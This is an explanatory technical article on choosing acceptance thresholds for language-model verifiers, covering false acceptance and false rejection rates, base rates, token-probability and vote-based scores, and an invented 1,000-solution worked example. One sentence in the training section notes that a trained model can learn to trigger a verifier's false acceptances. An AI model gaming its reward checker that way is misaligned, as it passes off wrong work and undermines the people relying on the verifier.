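# Setting the acceptance threshold of a language-model verifier: trading false acceptance against false rejection

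## Verdicts, scores and the two kinds of error

A language-model verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. Much of the literature calls it a judge. The model or agent that wrote the solution is the generator, and the verifier's stated decision, accept or reject, is its verdict. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 12 benchmarks to study verifiers that have no reference answer to compare against. These verifiers write out their reasoning and end with a word such as "correct" or "incorrect".

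A verifier can accept an incorrect solution, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate (FA below) is the share of *incorrect* solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate (FR) is the share of *correct* solutions that it rejects. The base rate (p) is the share of submitted solutions that are correct. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and it depends on the base rate.

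In some domains, programs can do the checking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a key, from execution-based checkers, which run code against tests or put a formal proof through a proof checker, and from verifiers that are language models. A language model can also assess material that has no key or test suite. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on tasks in a computer terminal, the verifier receives the task and a log of an agent's commands and their outputs. It is prompted to judge whether the attempt completed the task as specified, and it writes a brief analysis followed by a number between 0 and 1.

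### Where verifiers are used

The simplest way to use a verifier is to generate many solutions (64 per problem in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues) and keep the ones it accepts. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, study a variant that draws solutions one at a time until the verifier accepts one. If the generator is sometimes right, the chance that the final solution is correct approaches the verifier's precision as the limit on draws increases. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as that precision minus the generator's accuracy without the verifier. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts per problem than with three, as expected, because it describes the improvement approached with many draws.

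Choosing among samples needs no threshold, because only the ranking matters. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) describes a simple version for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. The system samples several candidate actions, asks the verifier about each one several times, averages the answers with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and carries out the action with the highest average. Choosing well can help a lot. When *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts from the whole leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of terminal tasks, at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, so a verifier that always found a successful attempt would nearly solve the benchmark. But pure selection submits something even when every candidate is bad, so a system that should be able to submit nothing still needs a threshold.

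In training, the verdict becomes the reward. A false acceptance then rewards a wrong solution and a false rejection leaves a correct one unrewarded. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what this does under GRPO, a training algorithm that samples several solutions to one problem and reinforces those with above-average reward. In their model the direction of learning depends on a single quantity, Youden's index:

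J = 1 − FA − FR

If J is positive, correct solutions gradually take over. If it is zero, training drifts, and if negative, wrong solutions take over. Experiments that trained a small model on Python tasks, with rewards flipped at random, reproduced the boundary at zero. Random flips are a mild form of error, though. Gupta and Joshi find across their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, since a false acceptance that the trained model can learn to trigger may stall or wreck training even when it is rare at the start.

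The last use is sorting work for human review. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider AI-written solutions to research problems, where correct solutions are rare and expert time is short. The verifier discards some candidates and experts read the rest. The average number of candidates that the experts read for each correct solution they find is

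1 + (1 − p) × FA / (p × (1 − FR))

Here false acceptances take up reading time and false rejections lose discoveries. In reference checking, false rejections take up time instead, because a person has to review every entry that a tool flags. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations and found that they wrongly flagged from 4.3% to 70.2% of valid references, depending on the tool.

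### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Written in terms of the two error rates, it is

accuracy = p × (1 − FR) + (1 − p) × (1 − FA)

so the base rate decides how much each error counts. Suppose that 2% of submitted solutions are correct. A "verifier" that rejects everything without reading it is then 98% accurate, and it never finds a single correct solution. Nie and colleagues give this as their reason for abandoning accuracy as a target in scientific discovery.

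A verifier that rejects every solution is right about all the incorrect ones. Compared with it, a real verifier gains one correct verdict for each correct solution it accepts and loses one for each incorrect solution it accepts, so its accuracy is higher only if more than half of the solutions it accepts are correct. When correct solutions are rare, even a very useful verifier can be less accurate than one that rejects everything.

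Some verifiers reject everything in practice. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden test cases. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. In the records that allowed a breakdown by task, programs that rejected every test case of their task produced 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. Since 3,427 of the test cases are invalid, a program that rejected them all would be about 69% accurate. Yin and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid solutions accepted and the share of invalid solutions rejected, rescaled so that always giving the same verdict scores zero. The study tested programs written by models rather than verdicts given by models, but the metric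 is calculated the same way for both.

Accuracy misleads in the other direction when *bad* items are the rare ones. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which violated a policy. One judge missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses. The other missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 89.5% to 84.7%, although it missed nearly twice as many violations. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better because its balanced accuracy is higher. That is right for their purpose, which is comparing how often different models misbehave. For other purposes, the better judge depends on how bad a missed violation is relative to a wrongly flagged response, which neither figure measures.

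Even at a moderate base rate, accuracy does not show which kind of error a verifier makes. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge 350 olympiad-style proofs, 153 of them correct. It was right on 88.29%. Its 41 mistakes were 33 false rejections and 8 false acceptances, giving a false rejection rate of 21.57% and a false acceptance rate of 4.06%. Their own system, which adds formally checked evidence, raised accuracy to 93.71% entirely by reducing false rejections from 33 to 14. The number of flawed proofs accepted stayed at 8.

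Most published language-model verifiers lean the other way, towards accepting. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six vision-language models check their own answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average, and false acceptance exceeded false rejection in 27 of 30 combinations of model and data set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the judges in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accepted about 51% of wrong answers and 93% of correct ones. But models can differ widely on the same test. In the proof-checking test in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), one Llama model accepted 84% of all proofs, while DeepSeek 3.1 rejected 200 out of 300. The only way to know which way a new verifier leans is to measure both its false acceptance rate and its false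 rejection rate.

The two error rates also depend on different factors. Zhou and colleagues found that harder problems raise false rejections with no clear effect on false acceptances, while stronger generators mainly raise false acceptances because their errors are harder to spot. Lu and colleagues found that models that are better at solving problems are also more accurate verifiers, but they accept more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or their own model family. A single accuracy figure would show the overall improvement but not the increase in these false acceptances.

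### What papers call "positive"

Published error rates use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses, depending on the task. When the task is to find correct solutions, "correct" is the positive class, so a false positive is a false acceptance. Rad and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi, and most work on filtering and training follow this convention. When the task is to detect errors, "flawed" is the positive class, so a false positive is a false rejection. Wang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and the proof-checking test with the Llama and DeepSeek models follow this second convention.

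| Term in the paper | If "correct" is positive | If "flawed" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | False acceptance | False rejection |
| False negative | False rejection | False acceptance |
| Recall | Share of correct solutions accepted | Share of flawed solutions rejected |
| Precision | Share of accepted solutions that are correct | Share of rejected solutions that are flawed |

Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives on MATH-500, and Wang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 21.57% for GPT-5.4. These figures measure opposite errors, so the lower one doesn't show that GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake less often. Precision is an even bigger problem, because swapping which class counts as positive turns it into a different quantity. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used a language model to find errors in published AI papers, defines precision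 as the share of flagged issues that are real mistakes, which doesn't measure how much of the unflagged work is sound.

The text below uses "acceptance" and "rejection" even where the original paper uses other terms, and "precision" always means the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

### An example with 1,000 solutions

If a verifier outputs only "accept" or "reject", there is no threshold to adjust. Trading one kind of error against the other requires a score for each solution, which is higher when the verifier more strongly favors accepting it. The system then accepts any solution that scores at or above the threshold. One easy way to get a score is to ask the verifier for its verdict several times and count the accept votes.

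Every later calculation uses the following invented data set. A generator produced 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are correct and 800 incorrect, so the base rate is 20%. The verifier judges each solution five times.

| Accept votes out of 5 | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 36 | 56 |
| 3 | 20 | 64 |
| 2 | 12 | 96 |
| 1 | 8 | 184 |
| 0 | 4 | 360 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

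The verifier's votes help distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, since 60% of the correct solutions get five yes votes, compared with 5% of the incorrect ones. But unanimous votes are sometimes wrong. Forty incorrect solutions get five yes votes, and four correct ones get five no votes.

If a solution needs at least three votes to be accepted, which is an ordinary majority, the system accepts 120 + 36 + 20 = 176 correct solutions and 40 + 56 + 64 = 160 incorrect ones.

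| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 176 | 24 | 200 |
| Incorrect | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 336 | 664 | 1,000 |

The false rejection rate is 24/200, or 12%, and the false acceptance rate is 160/800, or 20%. Precision is 176/336, or 52.4%, so nearly half of the solutions the verifier accepts are flawed, even though it rejects four out of five flawed solutions. This happens because flawed solutions outnumber sound ones four to one, so the verifier accepts almost as many flawed solutions (160) as sound ones (176). A paper on error detection would treat rejection as the positive verdict and report the precision of these same verdicts as 640/664, or 96.4%.

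The verifier's accuracy is 81.6%, only 1.6 points higher than rejecting every solution would score. That small gain badly understates the verifier's usefulness, because it keeps 176 of the 200 correct solutions while discarding two thirds of all solutions. An expert checking solutions in random order would read an average of five for each correct one found. If the expert reads only the 336 solutions the verifier accepts, that average falls to about 1.9, but 24 correct solutions are lost.

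If the two error rates stay the same but the base rate falls to 2%, 200 of 10,000 solutions are correct. The verifier still accepts 176 correct solutions, but it now also accepts 1,960 incorrect ones. Precision drops to 8.2%, and accuracy is 80.2%, far below the 98% achieved by rejecting every solution. Yet the expert reads about 12 solutions for each correct one, compared with 50 without the verifier, so the verifier is arguably doing more good than before.

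Requiring four votes instead of three would lower false acceptances and raise false rejections. Each threshold yields a pair of error rates, called its operating point. As Nie and colleagues stress, moving the threshold only selects among the operating points possible with the verifier's scores. It cannot make the verifier better at telling sound work from flawed work.

Someone setting up a verifier has these decisions to make, roughly in this order:

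1. What to use as the score when the verifier gives a single verdict.
2. Whether to ask more than once, and how to combine the answers.
3. Which labelled solutions to measure the two error rates on, and how many of them.
4. How to compare the available operating points, and whether the scores separate correct from incorrect solutions well enough to be worth using.
5. Whether to treat a score as a probability of being correct, or only as a ranking.
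6. Where to put the threshold, given the base rate and the cost of each error.
7. Whether the verifier may abstain on some cases, and which model or person takes those cases over.
8. What to monitor afterwards, and what should trigger a new measurement.

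## Getting a score from a single verdict

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. A verifier that answers "Yes" has therefore already computed the probability of "Yes", which can be used as a score without an extra model call.

### Reading the probability of "Yes"

The procedure has four steps:

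1. Give the verifier the problem and the solution, and end the prompt with a question that takes a one-word answer, such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?"
2. Request the log probabilities of the possible next tokens.
3. Convert them to probabilities. Add up those of every token that means yes ("Yes", "yes", "YES"), and separately those of every token that means no.
4. Divide the yes total by the sum of the two totals:

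score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) defines a judge's score as the total probability of the yes tokens divided by the total probability of the yes and no tokens together. This division, called renormalising, removes the probability that the model gave to all other tokens, and it can change which solution ranks higher. Suppose the yes tokens total 0.60 and the no tokens 0.20 for one solution, and 0.45 and 0.05 for another. The first solution has the higher P(Yes), but the second has the higher renormalised score, 0.90 against 0.75. The renormalised ranking is better because the other half of the second solution's probability went to openings such as "The" or "Let", which don't indicate either verdict.

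Some interfaces list only the 20 most probable tokens. If "No" is not on the list, its probability is below that of the last listed token, which puts a lower limit on the score. For scores close to 0 or 1, it helps to use log P(Yes) − log P(No) instead. Scores of 0.9990 and 0.9999 look alike, but on this scale they are 6.9 and 9.2.

Some verdicts are several tokens long. The verifier in *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) chooses among five labels, such as LEFT_CORRECT and UNKNOWN. To get the log probability of each label, the method adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. It then normalises across the five labels.

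The procedure also requires the model's next token to be its verdict, which often isn't the case. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on under 3%. Reading a verdict from the first token anyway mostly returned whichever response came first in the prompt. On the 924 pairs concerned, swapping the two responses flipped this forced reading 89.7% of the time, against 47.5% for verdicts read after the judge had finished writing. A verifier that sees one solution at a time can't have this order bias, but renormalising has a similar weakness there. If P(Yes) is 0.009 and P(No) is 0.001, the score is 0.9, even though the two tokens together have only 1% of the probability. A simple safeguard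 is to store P(Yes) + P(No) with every score and to distrust the score when that sum is small.

### Why a bare verdict allows only one operating point

If the verifier's only output is "yes" or "no", every threshold accepts the same solutions, except those that accept or reject everything. Gulati and Wunder call the sampled verdict a one-bit degradation of the token score.

Over the five rounds in the example data, the verifier accepted in 836 of its 1,000 judgments of correct solutions and in 992 of its 4,000 judgments of incorrect ones. A single verdict per solution therefore gives, on average, a false rejection rate of 16.4% and a false acceptance rate of 24.8%. With only that verdict, the only way to reduce false acceptances is to reject some of the accepted solutions at random. Rejecting half of them lowers the false acceptance rate to 12.4% but raises the false rejection rate to 58.2%,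 and precision stays at 45.7%. A score with more values does far better, since requiring four accept votes out of five gives a false acceptance rate of 12% with a false rejection rate of only 22%.

A bare verdict also depends on an implicit threshold that nobody chose and that nothing about the task justifies. With one yes token and one no token, a model that always outputs the more probable of the two accepts exactly the solutions whose renormalised score is above 0.5.

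### Zhang and colleagues' generative verifier

Verifiers that use this score largely follow *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). Earlier verifiers were usually discriminative, meaning a language model was retrained as a classifier that reads the problem and solution and outputs a number between 0 and 1, without writing any text. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the model's ability to write and trained it to answer a question.

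In the direct version, each training example consists of a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The target is "Yes" if the solution is correct and "No" if it isn't. At test time the score is

r = P(Yes | problem, solution, question)

The score is not renormalised, but a model trained to answer this question with one of two words should give little probability to any other answer. The training data also include correct solutions for the model to imitate, which made it a better verifier on every task, although too large a share of them made it worse.

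The second version reasons first. After the prompt "Let's verify step by step", the verifier writes a rationale v that checks the solution, and then answers the same question. Different runs produce different rationales, some of them mistaken, so the final score averages over K of them:

r = (1/K) × Σ P(Yes | problem, solution, vᵢ, question), with i from 1 to K

The standard setting is K = 32. The paper calls this majority voting, but the formula averages probabilities and doesn't count verdicts.

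To learn this, the verifier needs example rationales. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro check solutions and kept the rationales that ended in the right verdict. This filter alone lets many bad rationales through, because a guess is right half the time. So they also showed Gemini a reference solution, meaning any model-written solution that reached the correct answer, which made errors easier to find. The verifier never saw the reference during training, since it would have none at test time. Choosing among 16 solutions per problem, a 7-billion-parameter verifier picked a correct one for 91.7% of problems when trained on rationales written with a reference, compared with 87.8% when trained on rationales written without one.

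Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems with a single answer, and 92.8% when a verifier built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model chose among its answers. The 2025 conference version of *Generative Verifiers* gives 93.4% for the second figure. In that version, a verifier trained only on grade-school problems also raised the score on harder competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. The direct verifier did about as well as a discriminative verifier or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning.

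One example shows how reasoning helps. Someone spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of the time spent editing. The solution correctly finds a total of 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12%. The right answer is 20%. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.84. The reasoning verifier recalculated the last step and gave the solution an average score of 0.25.

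These headline results come from best-of-N selection, which submits the highest-scoring of N solutions to each problem. This depends only on how the verifier ranks solutions to the same problem, so the results don't show the error rates at a fixed threshold. For example, the correct and flawed solutions might score 0.95 and 0.80 on an easy problem, but 0.60 and 0.30 on a hard one. Choosing the higher score succeeds both times, yet any threshold that rejects the flawed solution to the easy problem also rejects the correct solution to the hard one. A verifier could therefore be very good at selecting among solutions but poor at deciding whether to accept each one. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction and also report how often the verifier classifies individual solutions correctly, but that accuracy combines false acceptances and false rejections.

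### Scores with more than two levels

A yes-or-no question is the simplest case of a more general method. The verifier rates the solution on a scale, and the score is the average of the scale's values weighted by the probability of each:

score = Σ P(value) × value

If "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0, the expected value is the renormalised P(Yes). On a scale from 1 to 5, suppose one solution gets a 5 with probability 0.35, a 4 with 0.55 and a 3 with 0.10, while another gets a 4 with 0.55, a 3 with 0.35 and a 2 with 0.10. The most probable rating is 4 for both, but the expected values are 4.25 and 3.45.

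The probabilities must add up to 1 over the rating tokens alone, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) stress in *TrustJudge*. Dividing each probability by their total achieves this. A softmax also works if it is applied to the log probabilities, but the formula printed in the paper applies it to the probabilities themselves, which flattens the distribution, turning 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.69 and 0.31.

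*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the expected value (the mean) with the most probable rating (the mode). Four judges, GPT-4o and three smaller open models, tried to identify which of two responses people had preferred. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test set. Much of the advantage came from ties. When the judges rated responses separately on a nine-point scale without reasoning first, the mode gave both responses the same rating in 17% of cases for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied cases, the mean picked the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B.

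The most extensive results for verifying agents come from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Its prompt shows the verifier two attempts at a task and asks it to analyze them, then rate each on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters because each letter is a single token, while a number such as 17 may take more than one. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated attempts at terminal tasks, using only the most probable rating produced ties on 26.7% of pairs, while using the expected value of the rating produced none. Increasing the number of scoring tokens from 1 to 20 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging over three criteria (whether the attempt met the specification, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs showed errors) raised it to 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any single criterion.

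One pair of attempts at speeding up a database query, judged 100 times, shows what happens to the ties:

| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Flawed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable rating, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected value, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The coarse judge chose between the options only 12 times, and was right each time. Breaking its ties at random would give 56 right choices on average. The expected value does better than that, so it does extract information, but it also produces 31 wrong rankings that the coarse judge would have reported as ties.

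The better scores improved selection moderately. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench V2 tasks in single attempts. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 86.5%, while a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, selection raised the average from 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect choice would have reached 84.4%.

All these tests compare solutions with each other, which leaves two problems for setting a threshold. First, when a prompt contains two solutions, the rating of one may depend on the other, so a threshold should use ratings from prompts with one solution each. Second, the absolute differences between scores can be tiny. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that many scores from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, and many gaps between the two best candidates, cluster tightly. Small gaps can be enough for selecting a solution, but when scores are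 clustered, a small change in a threshold among them changes the verdict on many solutions.

The best rating scale varies with the judge and the data set. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and data set, and each range was the best in at least one. The expected value of the rating beat the most probable rating in most runs. Choosing the range on separate validation data worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

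### What reasoning does to the last token

Asking a verifier to reason before it answers changes what the token probability measures. Without reasoning, P(Yes) reflects all of the model's doubts about the problem and solution. With reasoning, the token follows text that usually supports one verdict, and it may only repeat that verdict. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes a problem-solving model's confidence before thinking, which estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, from its confidence afterwards, which estimates how likely its particular answer is to be right.

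The probability that a reasoning verifier ends up accepting is an average over all the rationales it could write:

P(accept) = average over rationales v of P(Yes | v)

Each call produces one rationale, and so one term of this average. If each term is close to 0 or 1, the verdict token's probability adds almost no information to the verdict itself, and uncertainty appears as disagreement between runs.

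Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning narrowed the judge's rating distribution in all 12 settings for which they report the measurement, covering GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the distribution's standard deviation, with the rating scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o rated single responses on RewardBench, one of the two test sets, reasoning reduced the standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039. When GPT-4o had to name the better of two responses, reasoning reduced it from 0.065 to 0.002, which leaves almost no variation to use as a score.

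The scores printed in *Generative Verifiers* also suggest that averaging the probabilities gives nearly the same result as counting verdicts, though three examples are few. If the two are nearly the same, scores averaged over 32 rationales should be close to multiples of 1/32. The song solution's score, given to four decimals in the first version, is 0.2498. If 8 of the 32 rationales had ended in near-certain acceptance and 24 in near-certain rejection, the average would be 0.25. Another flawed solution, to a competition problem, has a score of 0.438, and 14/32 is 0.4375. A third has a score of 0.0015, close to 0/32.

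In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check summaries and factual claims, writing an analysis and a verdict in JSON, a structured data format. On three public data sets, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. The probabilities were also little help in telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The chance that a right verdict had a higher probability than a wrong one was between 37% and 52%, where random guessing would give 50%. For three Qwen3.5 models it was between 32% and 49%, so wrong verdicts often had the higher probability. Qi and colleagues blame the JSON format, but their comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the reasoning.

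Models that solve problems also tend to reach their answer well before they finish reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. If verifiers behave similarly, they decide long before they generate the verdict token. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning usually made token-based confidence a worse guide to how often the answer was right. Reasoning made agreement across repeated samples a better guide in all 16 cases with a comparison.

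These results seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning made Zhang and colleagues' verifier much better. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that, with the mean as the score, judges that did not reason beat judges that did in 30 of 40 cases, which strengthens the apparent conflict. Several differences between the two experiments explain most of it.

- **Training.** Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier on rationales that found real errors. Wang, Zhang and Choi prompted existing models for a brief explanation.
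- **Number of rationales.** Zhang and colleagues averaged over 32 rationales, which restores the gradation that each one loses. Wang, Zhang and Choi used a single one, so their judges lost the gradation and got nothing back.
- **Task.** An arithmetic solution has steps to recompute, and recomputing them uncovers mistakes. Which response people prefer is often a matter of degree, with no decisive step to check.

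The third difference can't be the full explanation. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with the mean was 81.9% without reasoning and 70.2% with it. But the 40 cases exclude the format in which the judge only names the better response. Reasoning usually helped in that format, and one small judge's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without it. A judge that has to choose in a single word may need reasoning more than one that gives a rating.

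So reasoning can make the verdict more accurate while making its probability less informative. Reasoning is probably worth having for arithmetic, code or proofs, where checking steps finds errors, but a single reading of the verdict token's probability after reasoning deserves about as much trust as one vote. Averaging over several runs of the verifier fixes this. If the budget allows only one short call, a direct P(Yes) or a rating without reasoning gives a finer score. A rating after reasoning is a possible compromise, since the 20-level scores in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* follow an analysis and still produced no ties. A histogram of a few hundred scores shows whether a given system has this problem. If nearly all of them lie within 0.001 of 0 or 1, moving the threshold between those extremes will change few decisions.

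### When there are no token probabilities

Many of the strongest models don't return token probabilities. According to Qi and colleagues, as of March 2026 no Claude model returned them, and OpenAI's reasoning models didn't while reasoning was on. GPT-5.4 returned them only with reasoning off.

The simplest substitute is to ask the verifier for a number. If that number is its confidence in the *verdict*, it must be converted to a score, so 90% confidence in a rejection becomes 0.10. The numbers models write down are coarse and tend to be too high. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, GPT-5.5's ratings from 1 to 10 tied on 10.9% of the pairs. More thinking doesn't reliably help. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), deeper reasoning made models more confident on questions that they got wrong at every depth. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash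 predict the confidence levels that experts had attached to climate statements. Its overestimate grew from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as its thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens.

Another substitute uses the judge's written reasons. In VERDI, the judge splits its task into individual claims and checks each against a source document. A program then computes the share of reasoning steps that agree with the final verdict, how one-sided the findings on the individual claims are, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. It also counts words, negations and hedges such as "unclear". A logistic regression fitted on labelled examples combines these features into a confidence score, with no extra call to the judge.

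Qi and colleagues compared the methods on checks of AI-written text at a job-search company, with roughly 480 examples per check and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The figures are the chance that a right verdict gets a higher confidence than a wrong one:

| Check | Token probability | Stated confidence | Features of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text make factual claims about the person? | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
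| Are those claims accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Are the skills it mentions relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Does it avoid overpromising? | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

Each method is the best choice on some tasks. Features of the reasons work best where the judge has evidence to weigh claim by claim, and fail where it has none. The token probabilities that were useless on the public data sets are quite good here, so a poor result on one task is no reason to discard them on another. No refinement of the features will distinguish a judge that misreads the evidence and then argues consistently from one that is right. On FEVER, a public set of factual claims, 59% of the wrong verdicts came with reasons that agreed with the verdict at least 80% of the time. Using the features also requires labels, and weights fitted on one kind of text often did poorly on another.

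Another option is to use a second model's probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and computed the expected rating from Gemini's token probabilities. With one evaluation per pair, this ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores and 74.7% for Gemini using its own reasoning. The combination did better apparently because GPT-5.5 supplied the better analysis and Gemini a finer scale. This method requires a second call, and the score depends on how the second model reads the first one's text.

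The last substitute is to ask for the verdict several times and use the vote share, as in the example data. This works with any interface whose answers vary from run to run. Qi and colleagues rule out voting with GPT-5.4-mini because its interface offers no control over randomness when reasoning is on, but answers can still vary without that control. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, averaging 16 ratings from GPT-5.5, which also reveals no token probabilities, raised its accuracy from 74.9% to 79.1%. Each vote requires another run, and a few votes give only a rough estimate of the underlying probability. If a verifier would accept a solution 80% of the time, five out of five votes will be to accept about a third of the time.

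### Discriminative verifiers on a small budget

A verifier that reasons can use as much computation as the generator whose work it checks. A discriminative verifier reads the solution once and outputs a number, so it gives a graded score without the difficulties of getting one from tokens. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared it with Heimdall, a reasoning verifier built on a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations on average. Scoring them all with the small verifier added 2% to that. A single pass of Heimdall over the same solutions took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is more than generating them took and about 76 times as much as the small verifier used.

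Submitting the solution that the low-compute verifier scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for ignoring the verifier and submitting the most common final answer. With many candidates, some wrong solution is likely to get a very high score by chance. Combining the scores with answer frequency worked better than using either alone. Adding up the scores for each distinct answer and choosing the largest total gave 68.8%, and a variant that averages the scores and penalises rare answers gave 69.1%.

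Using less computation for verification leaves more for generating solutions. With equal total computation, these combinations outperformed the reasoning verifier up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, roughly the amount needed to generate 32 solutions and score them with little computation. Measured by time on a single processor, the advantage lasted up to 22.5 minutes per problem and reached 15.3 percentage points at 13.8 minutes. Above those limits, additional solutions helped less and the reasoning verifier did better.

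That comparison involves choosing an answer from many, and part of the success comes from agreement among the solutions. A system that must accept or reject a single proof or program has no other answers to count, so it would rely on the score alone, which did worse than a plain vote. Montgomery and colleagues also trained their verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones only within each group, which does little to make the same cut-off work for different problems. The discriminative verifiers in *Generative Verifiers* suit a threshold better because they learned to output a value near 1 for correct solutions and near 0 for incorrect ones, whatever the problem. When compute is limited, that kind of discriminative verifier and a direct P(Yes) are the natural candidates for judging single solutions, since both need only one pass over the solution.

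## Combining repeated verdicts

With the vote share as the score, the system accepts a solution if at least k of its n verdicts say accept, so each value of k is a threshold. If k equals n, a single objection rejects the solution. If k is just over half of n, the majority decides. If k is 1, a single approval is enough. The five possible rules give these results on the example data:

| Accept votes needed | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | False rejection | False acceptance | Precision |
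|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (any objection rejects) | 120 | 40 | 40% | 5% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 156 | 96 | 22% | 12% | 61.9% |
| 3 (majority) | 176 | 160 | 12% | 20% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 188 | 256 | 6% | 32% | 42.3% |
| 1 (any approval accepts) | 196 | 440 | 2% | 55% | 30.8% |

All five rows use the same 5,000 verdicts, so trying another rule requires no new verdicts. There is no mathematical reason to prefer the majority rule to the other four, but here it has lower false rejection and false acceptance rates than a single verdict, which has rates of 16.4% and 24.8% respectively. Raising the requirement from three votes to five rejects 120 more flawed solutions, but also 56 more sound ones.

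### What independent verdicts would achieve

Suppose that every verdict on a given kind of solution accepts with the same probability a, independently of the others. For incorrect solutions a is the false acceptance rate of one verdict, and for correct ones it is 1 minus the false rejection rate. The chance that at least k of n verdicts accept is then

P(accept) = Σ C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j from k to n

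where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j verdicts out of n. For the two extreme rules this reduces to aⁿ (all accept) and 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ (at least one accepts).

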